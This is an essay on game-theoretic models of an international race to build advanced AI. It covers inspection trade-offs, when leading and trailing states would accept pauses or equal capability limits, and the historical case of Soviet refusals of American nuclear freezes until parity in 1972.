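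Whether the leader attacks depends on the size of the shift. If the rising state's chance of winning would rise only to 40%, the leader could still keep 68% by waiting, so it wouldn't attack. Powell shows that in this kind of case, patient states fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If *d* is one-fifth, they fight when the chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

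Fearon's example from 1914 involves the same difficulty. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans in return for peace with Austria and Germany. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there, and Austria would have had to accept it. He thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

Arms control can solve the problem by stopping the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit its new strength to avoid being attacked. A verified freeze would stop the shift if the frozen capability were the only thing that mattered. But if the trailing state's economy keeps growing during the treaty, that state can leave later and race from a better position, which the leader also has to worry about.

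A more generous limit can bring the problem back. Both sides in the earlier example would prefer a 35–65 ratio to the race. But suppose that, once the trailing state had built up to 35%, it could expect to reach 65% in a new race. After costs, that would be worth 55 to it, so it would demand at least 55%, leaving the leader with no more than 45%. The leader could have had 50 by racing at the start, so it might reject the ratio even though it likes the terms, because it doesn't believe they would last. The trailing state similarly worries that the leader could break a freeze and pull further ahead.

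How much this matters for AI depends on how far AI could shift military power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument and concludes that the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence is significant. Fearon is more sceptical, arguing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence possible. Even a state with a huge AI lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

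If Fearon is right, the leading state has less to fear from being overtaken, and a nuclear-armed trailing state has less to fear from losing the race. That makes war less likely, but it also weakens one of the trailing state's reasons to want a deal. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that political leaders will act on what they believe about AI. A government that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless may be desperate for a limit, or ready to attack, even if it is mistaken.

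### What inspectors see

Between the wars, Britain feared exposing its low stocks. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of problem the transparency–security trade-off, and they use a formal model to work out when it prevents a deal.

In the model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring state rewards the first for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The monitoring has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, this requires

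[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds, τ is the chance of detecting one that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the largest reward the deal can support, *G* is the gain from successful arming compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. (A successful effort becomes known, so the cheater loses the reward then as well.)

With λ at one-half, *S* at 20, *G* at 40 and *k* at 5, the monitoring state needs at least a 50% chance of detecting cheating. If the gain from cheating rises from 40 to 46, the state needs at least an 80% chance. Faster or more decisive weapons raise this gain, so they require closer monitoring.

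If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the monitored state has to allow inspections, and more access may also help its rival attack or outbuild it. Suppose a state will comply only if cheating has at least an 80% chance of being detected, but any access that raises the chance above 60% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

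Their most striking evidence is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

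Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would have been avoided. That seems a bit too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to dislike permanent inspections. The pattern of obstruction is still good evidence that Saddam's concern for his own safety was a large part of the explanation.

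Revealing its forces to inspectors can endanger a weaker state more than a stronger one. If inspectors learn where a state's ten missile launchers are, their government may be able to destroy all ten, whereas a state with a thousand launchers could lose ten and still retaliate. Perry World House also expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. A weak state may also depend on its rivals overestimating its strength. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet security depended partly on hiding weakness when Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for mutual aerial inspection.

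Coe and Vaynman emphasize secrecy more than weakness. Inspections reveal less new information about a country with a free press and civilian-run facilities than about one where the government conceals its affairs and the army runs the relevant sites. Leading states also have secrets to protect. Between the wars, the United States worried that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines. In the 1980s, it concluded that it could not accept its own proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, because they would have exposed its stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

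In the opening example, the stalled state that expects 20% gains 15 points by accepting a freeze, so it should still sign if its loss from inspections is smaller than that gain. A rising state that is nearly indifferent to the freeze could refuse over a much smaller loss.

AI may make the trade-off severe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Which side would lose more depends on what the inspectors saw. The locations and weak points of data centres would be most useful to a state considering an attack, and a trailing state with few large sites has more reason to hide them. Inspections that revealed training methods, which developers would publish anyway under Plan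 A, could make a deal more attractive to the trailing state and less attractive to the leader.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the exposure by narrowing inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles became possible after the United States dropped its demand for nearly unlimited access. It instead proposed monitoring a single production facility with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

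## What game-theoretic models of an AI race say about the trailing side

In the last section's bargaining examples, racing was expensive but could not end in disaster for both states. Formal models of AI races add that risk, which gives each state a reason to hold back. But the leader and the trailing state gain different amounts from taking the risk, so it can deter only one of them.

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each competitor chooses how careful to be. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the competitor down, and the fastest one wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise the model and give its solution for two states that know each other's capability:

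leader's safety = Δ/η

trailing state's safety = (1 − η)Δ/η

In this model, a state's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins the race. Enmity (η) measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a state, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. With a capability gap (Δ) of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 50% and the trailing state's is 10%. The trailing state takes more risk, and a wider gap makes the leader more careful. The model doesn't include the option of signing an agreement, so it describes how a trailing state races but not whether it would rather stop.

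### A pause that keeps the leader's advantage

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose, out of self-interest, to pause work on superintelligence. Their model has five ingredients:

- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 at parity and grows with the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, measures how much worse it is to come second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
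- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins anyway.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the AI. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

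*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With Δ and σ both at 0.2, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the trailing state 27%. These odds hold even if both states pause, because one of them still wins in the end. The joint pause is more like a slow race with no risk of disaster.

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, *B* = (1 − s)/σ, which is 0.75 here. That raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 27% to 44%, or the leader's from 73% to 85%. A state resists this temptation, and keeps pausing alongside its rival, if

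C ≥ W(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − s) − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both pause. With W at 1, two equally capable states both pass this test once C reaches about 0.76. With a gap of 0.2, the trailing state needs a C of about 1.57, more than twice as much, while the leader passes at any C.

The leader has little to gain by racing. Its chance of winning rises to 85%, but 15% of those wins end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win is 72%, compared with 73% if it pauses. Racing raises the trailing state's chance of a safe win from 27% to 37%, so only the fear of disaster can deter it from racing.

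A different test applies when the rival is already racing. At parity, each state would then pause only if C were at least 2.16. With the gap, the leader needs just 0.70 and the trailing state 3.63. Putting the two tests together gives these outcomes:

| Cost of losing control (C) | At parity | With a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | both race |
| 1.0 | both race or both pause | leader pauses, trailing state races |
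| 1.8 | both race or both pause | both pause |
| 2.5 | both pause | both pause |

Roussel and his colleagues call the case where both must race "Preemption" and the case where both pause "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", either outcome is stable and the states have to coordinate on the better one. In "Subversion", the leader is careful and the trailing state uses the opportunity to overtake it.

When C is 1.0, the gap between the two states prevents a joint pause that equals could have sustained. When C is 1.8, the gap makes a joint pause more secure. Two equals might still race at that value because each fears that the other will, but a leader with this much to lose would pause whatever its rival did, so the trailing state doesn't fear that the leader will race.

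The trailing state's threshold also depends on how bad it would be to come second. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold drops from 1.57 to 0.80. Greater certainty about the technology raises the threshold, to 3.56 when σ is 0.1, because a weaker state that can't count on luck gains more from cutting corners.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly about researchers, the American public and Western governments. But in their model the trailing state is harder to persuade, so evidence about Chinese leaders would be more useful.

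### A deal that removes the advantage

Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach nearly the opposite result about who is reluctant. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses devices on AI chips that could verify or enforce an international agreement. Its appendix contains a simple model of whether states would keep to such an agreement, which Aarne and Petrie extend to whether states would join.

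The deal is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth more than that, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected value of racing is therefore

value of a win × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

Suppose, as in the paper's main example, that a win is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the trailing state. With these values, the trailing state signs an agreement on mutual limits, but the leader refuses.

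The trailing state prefers the deal by a wide margin. It would race only if its chance of winning rose above 74% or, with that chance still at 20%, if a win were worth more than 5.5 times as much as the deal. The leader prefers racing only slightly, and would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe at 17% instead of 10%.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to get the leader to agree. If the states can transfer value one for one, a concession worth a little over 0.08 is enough, and the trailing state could give up as much as 0.73 and still do better than by racing. So a leader that refuses an equal deal may only be starting to negotiate an unequal one, much as a trailing state may be when it refuses a freeze.

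### Why the two models disagree

The pause in the first model leaves the leader with a 73% chance of winning. The deal in the second model gives both states the same payoff, so the leader has to give up its advantage to sign.

A small change to Roussel and his colleagues' model makes the leader the reluctant party instead, even with the same gap and danger. Suppose the joint pause gave each state a 50% chance of winning, perhaps because the leader shared its methods, while a state that raced would have the same odds as before. The trailing state would have a 50% chance of a safe win by pausing and only 37% by racing, so it would pause at any C. The leader would have a 50% chance by pausing and 72% by racing, so it would pause only if C were at least about 1.75.

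Being behind can therefore make a state more willing or less willing to accept a limit, depending on whether the limit preserves the lead. A prediction that a trailing China would want "a pause" is incomplete without specifying which kind. The pause in Scott Alexander's dialogue, which had no provision for China to catch up, resembles the first deal. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which sets an equal ceiling on capability, is closer to the second.

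### Signing a deal and keeping it

In the first model, the trailing state is reluctant to keep pausing when nobody would stop it from racing, but that doesn't mean it would refuse to sign an agreement. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1, a joint pause is worth 0.27 to the trailing state and a joint race only 0.08. It prefers the joint pause to the joint race at every value of C. When C is below 1.57, though, its preferred outcome is to race while the leader pauses.

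Aarne and Petrie's numbers lead to a similar result if the deal preserves the lead. Suppose the two sides split the deal's total value of 2 80–20, matching each side's chance of winning. The trailing state would get 0.4, more than the 0.27 it expects from racing, and the leader would get 1.6. Both would sign, provided that refusing means a race and neither side can cheat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a trailing state that cheats during a pause. In the main example, the state is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from those ideas as it closes in on a leader that has stopped, so a secret programme that starts with the pause needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a programme that starts a year in needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years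 needs 5.7, even though the visible capability gap hasn't changed.

The leader has to discover the programme before it catches up. To deter cheating, inspectors need a monthly detection rate of at least

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*K* − *R*)]/*w*

where *K* is what a country gets if both comply, *T* is what it gets from cheating successfully, *R* is what it gets from an open race, and *w* is the number of months in which a discovery would still come in time. Gan sets these payoffs at 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0. At the start of the pause, with *w* at 12 months, inspectors need a rate of about 0.032, or roughly one discovery every 31 months. Each country is willing to pay for a rate of up to 0.056. The required rate passes that limit after 18.9 months, and from then on the deal can no longer hold.

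The deal in this example preserves each country's share of control, and a weaker trailing state has less reason to keep it. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race rather than 50%, honest cooperation is worth 2.32 to the trailing state, while successful cheating is still worth 3.2. The deal lasts 10.8 months in that case, and 2.9 months if the leader would win 60%.

A state that trails in capability but not in compute is also hard to bind to a deal. If it had as much compute as the leader but were six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no deal could start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make a deal possible.

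Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The value of cheating is especially uncertain. In his main example, a trailing state that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting, so cheating would benefit the trailing state only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. He also counts the expense of monitoring but not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman treat as the main obstacle.

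### When the trailing state is far behind

In Roussel and his colleagues' model, a state with almost no chance of winning still races unless C is high. At the baseline values, the threshold for C approaches 2.52 as the gap grows. Danger is the only downside to racing in the model, and a state that will almost certainly lose adds very little of it. But such a state also gains very little by racing. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1, racing while the leader pauses raises the trailing state's payoff by less than 0.04. If racing had a further downside, relative to pausing, worth even 4% of the value of a safe win, the state would pause. The prediction that a trailing state subverts the pause is therefore quite fragile at large gaps.

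*The IAEA Solution*, a draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), includes the cost of research and considers a different deal, similar to the nuclear nonproliferation bargain. Under this deal, the trailing state stops its own research, and the leader shares some of its older discoveries. The gap stays constant, and the leader is certain to reach "transformative AI" first.

This deal preserves the lead completely, yet the trailing state becomes more willing to accept it as the gap grows. A state that is far behind gives up very little chance of winning, saves the cost of research and gets technology it would have struggled to develop. The leader becomes less willing because it has less to fear from the race. In one example, the trailing state refuses when it is one discovery behind, both accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind.

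So a deal can preserve the lead and still attract a trailing state, if the leader compensates that state. But Stafford and Trager argue that a trailing state shouldn't trust a promise of regular cash, since the leader would stop paying once its rival had fallen too far behind to threaten a return to the race. Sharing knowledge instead would keep the trailing state close enough to make that threat.

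Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a state far behind tends to hold back. The most dangerous trailing state in their model is hostile and fairly close to the leader, since it can win only by deploying technology that is not yet safe. The shared risk falls if that state catches up.

### Whether one side's caution helps

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the two countries identical payoffs and chances, so their RAND model has no trailing state. It is still useful for finding out what drives the others. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates. Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays if

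(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the cautious country's chance of coming first and *c* the shared cost of acceleration. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, acceleration gains 1.6, and a shared cost of 1 doesn't prevent it. Raise *B* to 6, perhaps because the second country can cheaply adopt what the first invents, and the gain falls to 0.8. Mutual caution then becomes stable. A trailing state that expects to live well as a fast follower should likewise find a limit easier to keep.

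However, when the rival is already accelerating, a country in this model always accelerates too, no matter how large *c* is. Both countries bear the full cost as soon as either accelerates, so one country's caution doesn't make anyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every player equally doesn't slow the race, because it cancels out of the calculation.

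Roussel and his colleagues get a different result because only the winner's precautions matter in their model. A strong leader will probably win, so pausing alone makes disaster much less likely than it would if a trailing state did the same. If failed experiments by the eventual loser could also cause a catastrophe, the trailing state's restraint would be worth more, and the leader would have more reason to offer something in return.

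### How far to trust the assumptions

Most of these models treat each side's chance of winning as known, but governments can be badly wrong about it. A trailing state that overestimates its chance is more willing to accept the pause that preserves the lead and less willing to accept Aarne and Petrie's equal deal. If it thinks it is at parity, it accepts the pause at a C of 0.76 instead of 1.57, because it believes the pause gives it a 50% chance of winning. It refuses the equal deal if it puts its chance of winning above 74%.

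States can even be wrong about which of them trails. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the rapid American build-up partly to that belief. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In their model, making capabilities public reduces competition if it shows that the states are far apart, but may lead them to cut safety sharply if it shows that they are close. Disclosure is more dangerous than leaving each side to guess only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

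The models also assume that both governments see the same danger. Dropping this assumption changes the first result more than the second. If the leader puts C at 2 and the trailing state puts it at 1, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a trailing state that thinks AI is perfectly safe still values racing at only 0.30, so it signs. The leader's beliefs matter much more in that example, because it refuses if it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and accepts at 20%. Persuading Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous would therefore be essential for some deals but would hardly affect others.

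Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, with a fixed gap, so the trailing state can't race now and pause later. This is the most serious omission for the view that a trailing state will wait until it has caught up. Suppose it could catch up by racing for a few years at a 15% risk of catastrophe, after which both sides would pause. Waiting would be worth 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C, compared with 0.27 for pausing now, so the state would wait if C were below about 1.04. If it didn't expect to gain any ground, waiting would be worse than pausing now at any C. As in the bargaining examples, the decision depends on how the state expects the gap to change.

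Finally, each player in these models is a whole country with one set of preferences. Roussel and his colleagues point out that an American administration is also playing a four-year electoral game, in which the best move may be bad for the country in the long run. A Chinese leader might favour a limit that his military or AI companies would try to evade. A model with one Chinese player can't represent the difference between a government that refuses to comply and one that can't make its laboratories comply, and the two problems would need different inspections and concessions.

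## Freezes that would have kept the American lead: Soviet refusals until parity

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in long-range nuclear weapons from 1945 until about 1970, and American governments repeatedly offered it limits. Moscow rejected a missile freeze in 1964 but signed one in 1972, after it had caught up. This makes the Soviet case a good test of whether being behind makes a state want a deal, although most of the evidence here comes from American officials, who had to guess at Soviet motives.

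### Who disarms first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. The United States then had a handful of bombs, and the Soviet Union had none.

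Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months.

Both plans were meant to end with no bombs anywhere, so the two governments disagreed mainly about how to get there. Each plan faced the commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. If the arrangement had collapsed at that point, only the Americans would have had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

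The Soviet Union also had a good outside option. Its scientists were already working on a bomb, and they tested one in August 1949. Baruch's plan would have stopped them three years before that test. Stalin had other reasons to refuse, including the loss of the veto and the presence of foreign inspectors, so we can't tell how much the prospect of catching up mattered.

The United States formally withdrew the plan in 1955. By then it had concluded that nobody could verify the elimination of all existing bombs, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years. The delay had made a complete ban much harder to verify.

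### Why the CIA expected Soviet interest

In March 1964 a CIA analyst argued in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (Halpern, 1964) that the Soviet Union wanted arms control because it was behind, and that its leaders had more to gain from limits than the Americans did. At the least, they probably hoped to stop the gap from widening. At most, they hoped to shift the balance in their favour. Halpern thought they could realistically aim for a rough standoff within the decade without ruining their economic plans.

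His argument depended on what each country could build next. He estimated that the United States could add about 1,000 Minuteman missiles a year, at far less cost to the rest of its economy than the Soviet Union would bear. If one country can build 1,000 missiles next year and its rival can build 200, a ban on new missiles stops five times as many on the stronger side. An equal restriction can therefore help the weaker state even if the existing gap remains.

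Halpern also expected Moscow to keep competing in research, where secrecy would protect it. The Americans might lose interest in expensive weapons research once a treaty had limited missiles, and a Soviet breakthrough could then upset the balance. On this view, a trailing state might accept a limit on weapon numbers to move the race to a field where it had better chances.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had first tried other ways to make up for Soviet weakness. From 1958 to 1961 he exaggerated Soviet missile strength, but this encouraged the United States to build more missiles, and American officials then exposed the bluff. In 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from the island but not from Soviet territory, so deploying them in Cuba was a quick alternative to a crash programme to build intercontinental missiles.

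Halpern thinks that Khrushchev both sent the missiles to Cuba and withdrew them because he felt inferior. American superiority had usually made Soviet leaders cautious, but this time it provoked them into a gamble, then made them retreat once they understood the risk. In Halpern's account, Khrushchev turned to limited disarmament only after these schemes had failed. The fictional Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* similarly try theft and consider force before they seriously pursue a treaty.

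Halpern's paper was a working draft meant to start a discussion, and he admitted that his evidence about debates inside the Kremlin was largely indirect. He also noticed that many Soviet officers seemed to prefer building more weapons to limiting them. He did not think Moscow would tolerate the existing gap indefinitely, which counts against reading his paper as a prediction that it would accept a freeze.

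### The freeze that Johnson offered

Moscow already had such an offer. On 21 January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had proposed that the two countries explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear vehicles, offensive and defensive. These were mainly long-range missiles and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Freezing their characteristics would have restricted improvements as well as growth in numbers.

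American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 80 to 85 intercontinental missile launchers at the end of 1962 and would have 250 to 325 by mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963). The United States had more than 800 by the end of 1964. A freeze would have preserved an American advantage of roughly three to one.

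Soviet negotiators objected that the freeze left room for the multilateral force, a planned fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint NATO control, which they feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. They were right that the freeze left room for it, since American officials had agreed among themselves to protect the force. Those officials expected the freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, and the fleet might exist by then. Soviet negotiators also asked why the freeze excluded shorter-range tactical missiles.

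In August 1964 the Americans presented their verification plan. It didn't require either side to prove how many weapons it already had, which had been disputed in earlier talks, but the Soviets still considered the inspections excessive. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that some agreement might be possible if the United States dropped its demand for inspections, but he made no counter-offer.

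The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. Tsarapkin's hint suggests instead that inspection was the main obstacle. In that case, Moscow might have signed the same unequal freeze if it had not required inspectors.

A rival Soviet proposal makes the agency's reading more plausible. In September 1962 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, suggested that each superpower keep a small number of missiles during general disarmament. American officials understood him to mean perhaps fewer than 100 each. At 1964 force levels, the United States would have had to scrap more than 700 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union perhaps 200. Moscow was willing to let inspectors see the declared missiles at their launch sites under this plan. It would apparently accept some inspection if the limit also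 removed the American lead.

The United States rejected Gromyko's plan because it would have ended American superiority, closed foreign bases early in the process and provided no way to search for hidden missiles. The leading state was offering a freeze, and the trailing state a low, nearly equal ceiling. Halpern thought the Soviet plan showed what Moscow essentially wanted, which was two great military powers that were nearly equal and far ahead of everyone else.

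American officials considered adding reductions to make their freeze offer more attractive, but equal percentage cuts would have kept the same ratio. A 30% cut would have reduced 800 missiles to 560 and 300 to 210. The agency also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to agree to such cuts, because it would first have had to declare its forces and so formally admit that it was behind. In September 1965 the United States said publicly that it would explore significant reductions if talks on the freeze made progress, but Moscow did not respond.

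### Bomb material and the price of inspection

Johnson also renewed an older proposal to stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Each country would have kept most of what it already had, so this too was close to a freeze. The Soviet Union, whose stockpile was much smaller than the American one, rejected the proposal in 1964 because verification might reveal the stockpile's size and endanger Soviet security.

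Like the Soviet military, America's Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of its armed services, thought the value of a halt depended on who was ahead. They warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer be to America's advantage.

Khrushchev was more cooperative when limits did not require inspections. In April 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced that they would each cut production of bomb material, with no verification. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that the Soviet Union kept this promise, which illustrates why the Americans wanted inspections.

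In March of that year, an American diplomat had pointed out that Khrushchev's latest message ignored a suggestion about inspecting closed plants. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

Dobrynin's rule connects the two explanations for the Soviet refusals. A weak and secretive state had a lot to lose from inspection, so Moscow wanted a large benefit in return. Gromyko's plan would have abolished the American lead, which was a large enough benefit to justify letting inspectors into some launch sites. A freeze would only have stopped the lead from growing. Moscow could therefore accept a given amount of inspection in one deal and reject it in another, and a Soviet complaint about inspectors could partly be a complaint about the terms.

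### What Moscow signed while it was behind

In August 1963 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet Union was well behind in missiles at the time, so it didn't refuse every limit until it reached parity. The treaty went beyond a conduct rule because it restricted how the signatories could develop new weapons.

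The three governments had first tried to ban all tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Western powers insisted on inspecting suspicious events. After the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans and British asked for seven. He then agreed to a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. He withdrew his offer of inspections once the final negotiations began.

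The treaty suited the Soviet Union in other ways. It led in extremely powerful bombs, which it had recently tested, and the ban made it harder for the United States to catch up. The United States led in small weapons, but the Soviet Union could still improve its own through underground tests. Soviet officials made this argument publicly, apparently to answer critics at home, so they had a motive to exaggerate the benefits. But in 1965 the Joint Chiefs made much the same argument against a proposed ban on larger underground tests, fearing that the Soviets would keep their lead in large weapons while catching up in small ones.

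So the Soviet Union may not have trailed in the capability that the 1963 treaty restricted most. It trailed in the overall nuclear balance, but the treaty protected one of its few leads.

Khrushchev had political reasons as well. The treaty helped him isolate China, which refused to sign, and a calmer international climate made it easier to persuade his colleagues to accept military cuts. Halpern found signs that the high command disliked the treaty. Between its initialling and signing, the party newspaper, *Pravda*, praised it constantly, but the armed forces' newspaper, *Red Star*, printed nothing in its favour.

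That autumn the Soviet Union also supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Halpern believed the Soviets had no immediate interest in such weapons and were glad to avoid another expensive competition. The United States had no plans for them either. If neither side has begun to build a weapon, a ban doesn't preserve anyone's lead, and the state with less money has an extra reason to want it.

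### The belief that Moscow couldn't afford to catch up

Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed that the cost of the arms race would strain the Soviet economy so much that Moscow would concede nuclear superiority to the United States. James Cameron, in *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, argues that this belief rested on an American idea of modernisation, in which governments put living standards ahead of other goals. He sees a similar economic determinism behind the bombing strategy in Vietnam.

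The Soviet economy was probably under strain, because military and space programmes were taking scarce skills and materials away from investment and consumer goods. Halpern thought that a huge new programme for the chemical industry would probably prevent the Soviet Union from closing the missile gap by direct competition. He was also sure that Khrushchev had rejected a crash programme of new missiles.

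But American analysts had also seen evidence that Soviet leaders would accept the economic sacrifice. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies reported that these leaders were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", and thought they had recently chosen to put the military ahead of consumers. Yet in the same estimate the agencies saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, and they expected it to look for some other way to offset them.

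The agencies foresaw that the Soviets wouldn't accept inferiority, but not how they would overcome it. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, estimates in the 1960s did not recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments, and so generally underestimated the size of the Soviet force.

Johnson and McNamara were right to consider the cost of an arms race, but they seem to have judged it as an American government would. The Soviet leadership could let living standards suffer without facing an election, and it valued equality with the United States extremely highly.

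Cameron adds that Washington then became an obstacle too. When Moscow would not accept a treaty that kept it behind, the Johnson White House was unwilling to accept talks based on parity because it feared the political consequences at home. As late as 1968, the Joint Chiefs wanted any agreement to maintain overall American superiority in numbers.

### From a third of the American force to half as many again

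The Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles very quickly in the second half of the 1960s, while the United States stopped at 1,054 launchers.

| Date | Soviet launchers | American launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 250–325 (forecast for mid-year) | more than 800 (end of year) |
| October 1968 | about 900 | 1,054 |
| May 1972 | 1,618, including some under construction | 1,054 |

Soviet interest in a general limit grew as the gap closed. In January 1967 Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks. Kosygin was willing to exchange views, but Gromyko complained that the United States was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing situation. American officials seem to have understood this objection. In March they told Moscow that a deal should not freeze an advantage for either side and proposed a date for talks, but they received no reply.

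By December 1967, American officials expected the Soviet Union to match the United States in intercontinental launchers within a year, according to the State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967). They described two ways of persuading Moscow to limit its forces. The United States could stress that it was able to stay ahead and that competing was futile, or it could accept approximate parity and negotiate on that basis. The first approach had been the hope of the mid-1960s, but the launcher numbers were making it hard to sustain.

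In June 1968 Gromyko announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. The talks led to the Interim Agreement of May 1972, which froze the number of land-based intercontinental launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 50% more of these launchers than the United States. It could also have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, against 710 for the United States, but each side had to retire older launchers to reach its maximum.

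These totals overstate the Soviet position because they leave out bombers and warheads, in which the United States was ahead. "Parity" fairly describes the overall balance in 1972, but the Soviet Union was ahead in what the agreement counted.

Johnson's freeze would also have restricted improvements to missiles, which the 1972 agreement allowed, so the Soviet Union may have moved from refusal to acceptance partly because the terms had changed.

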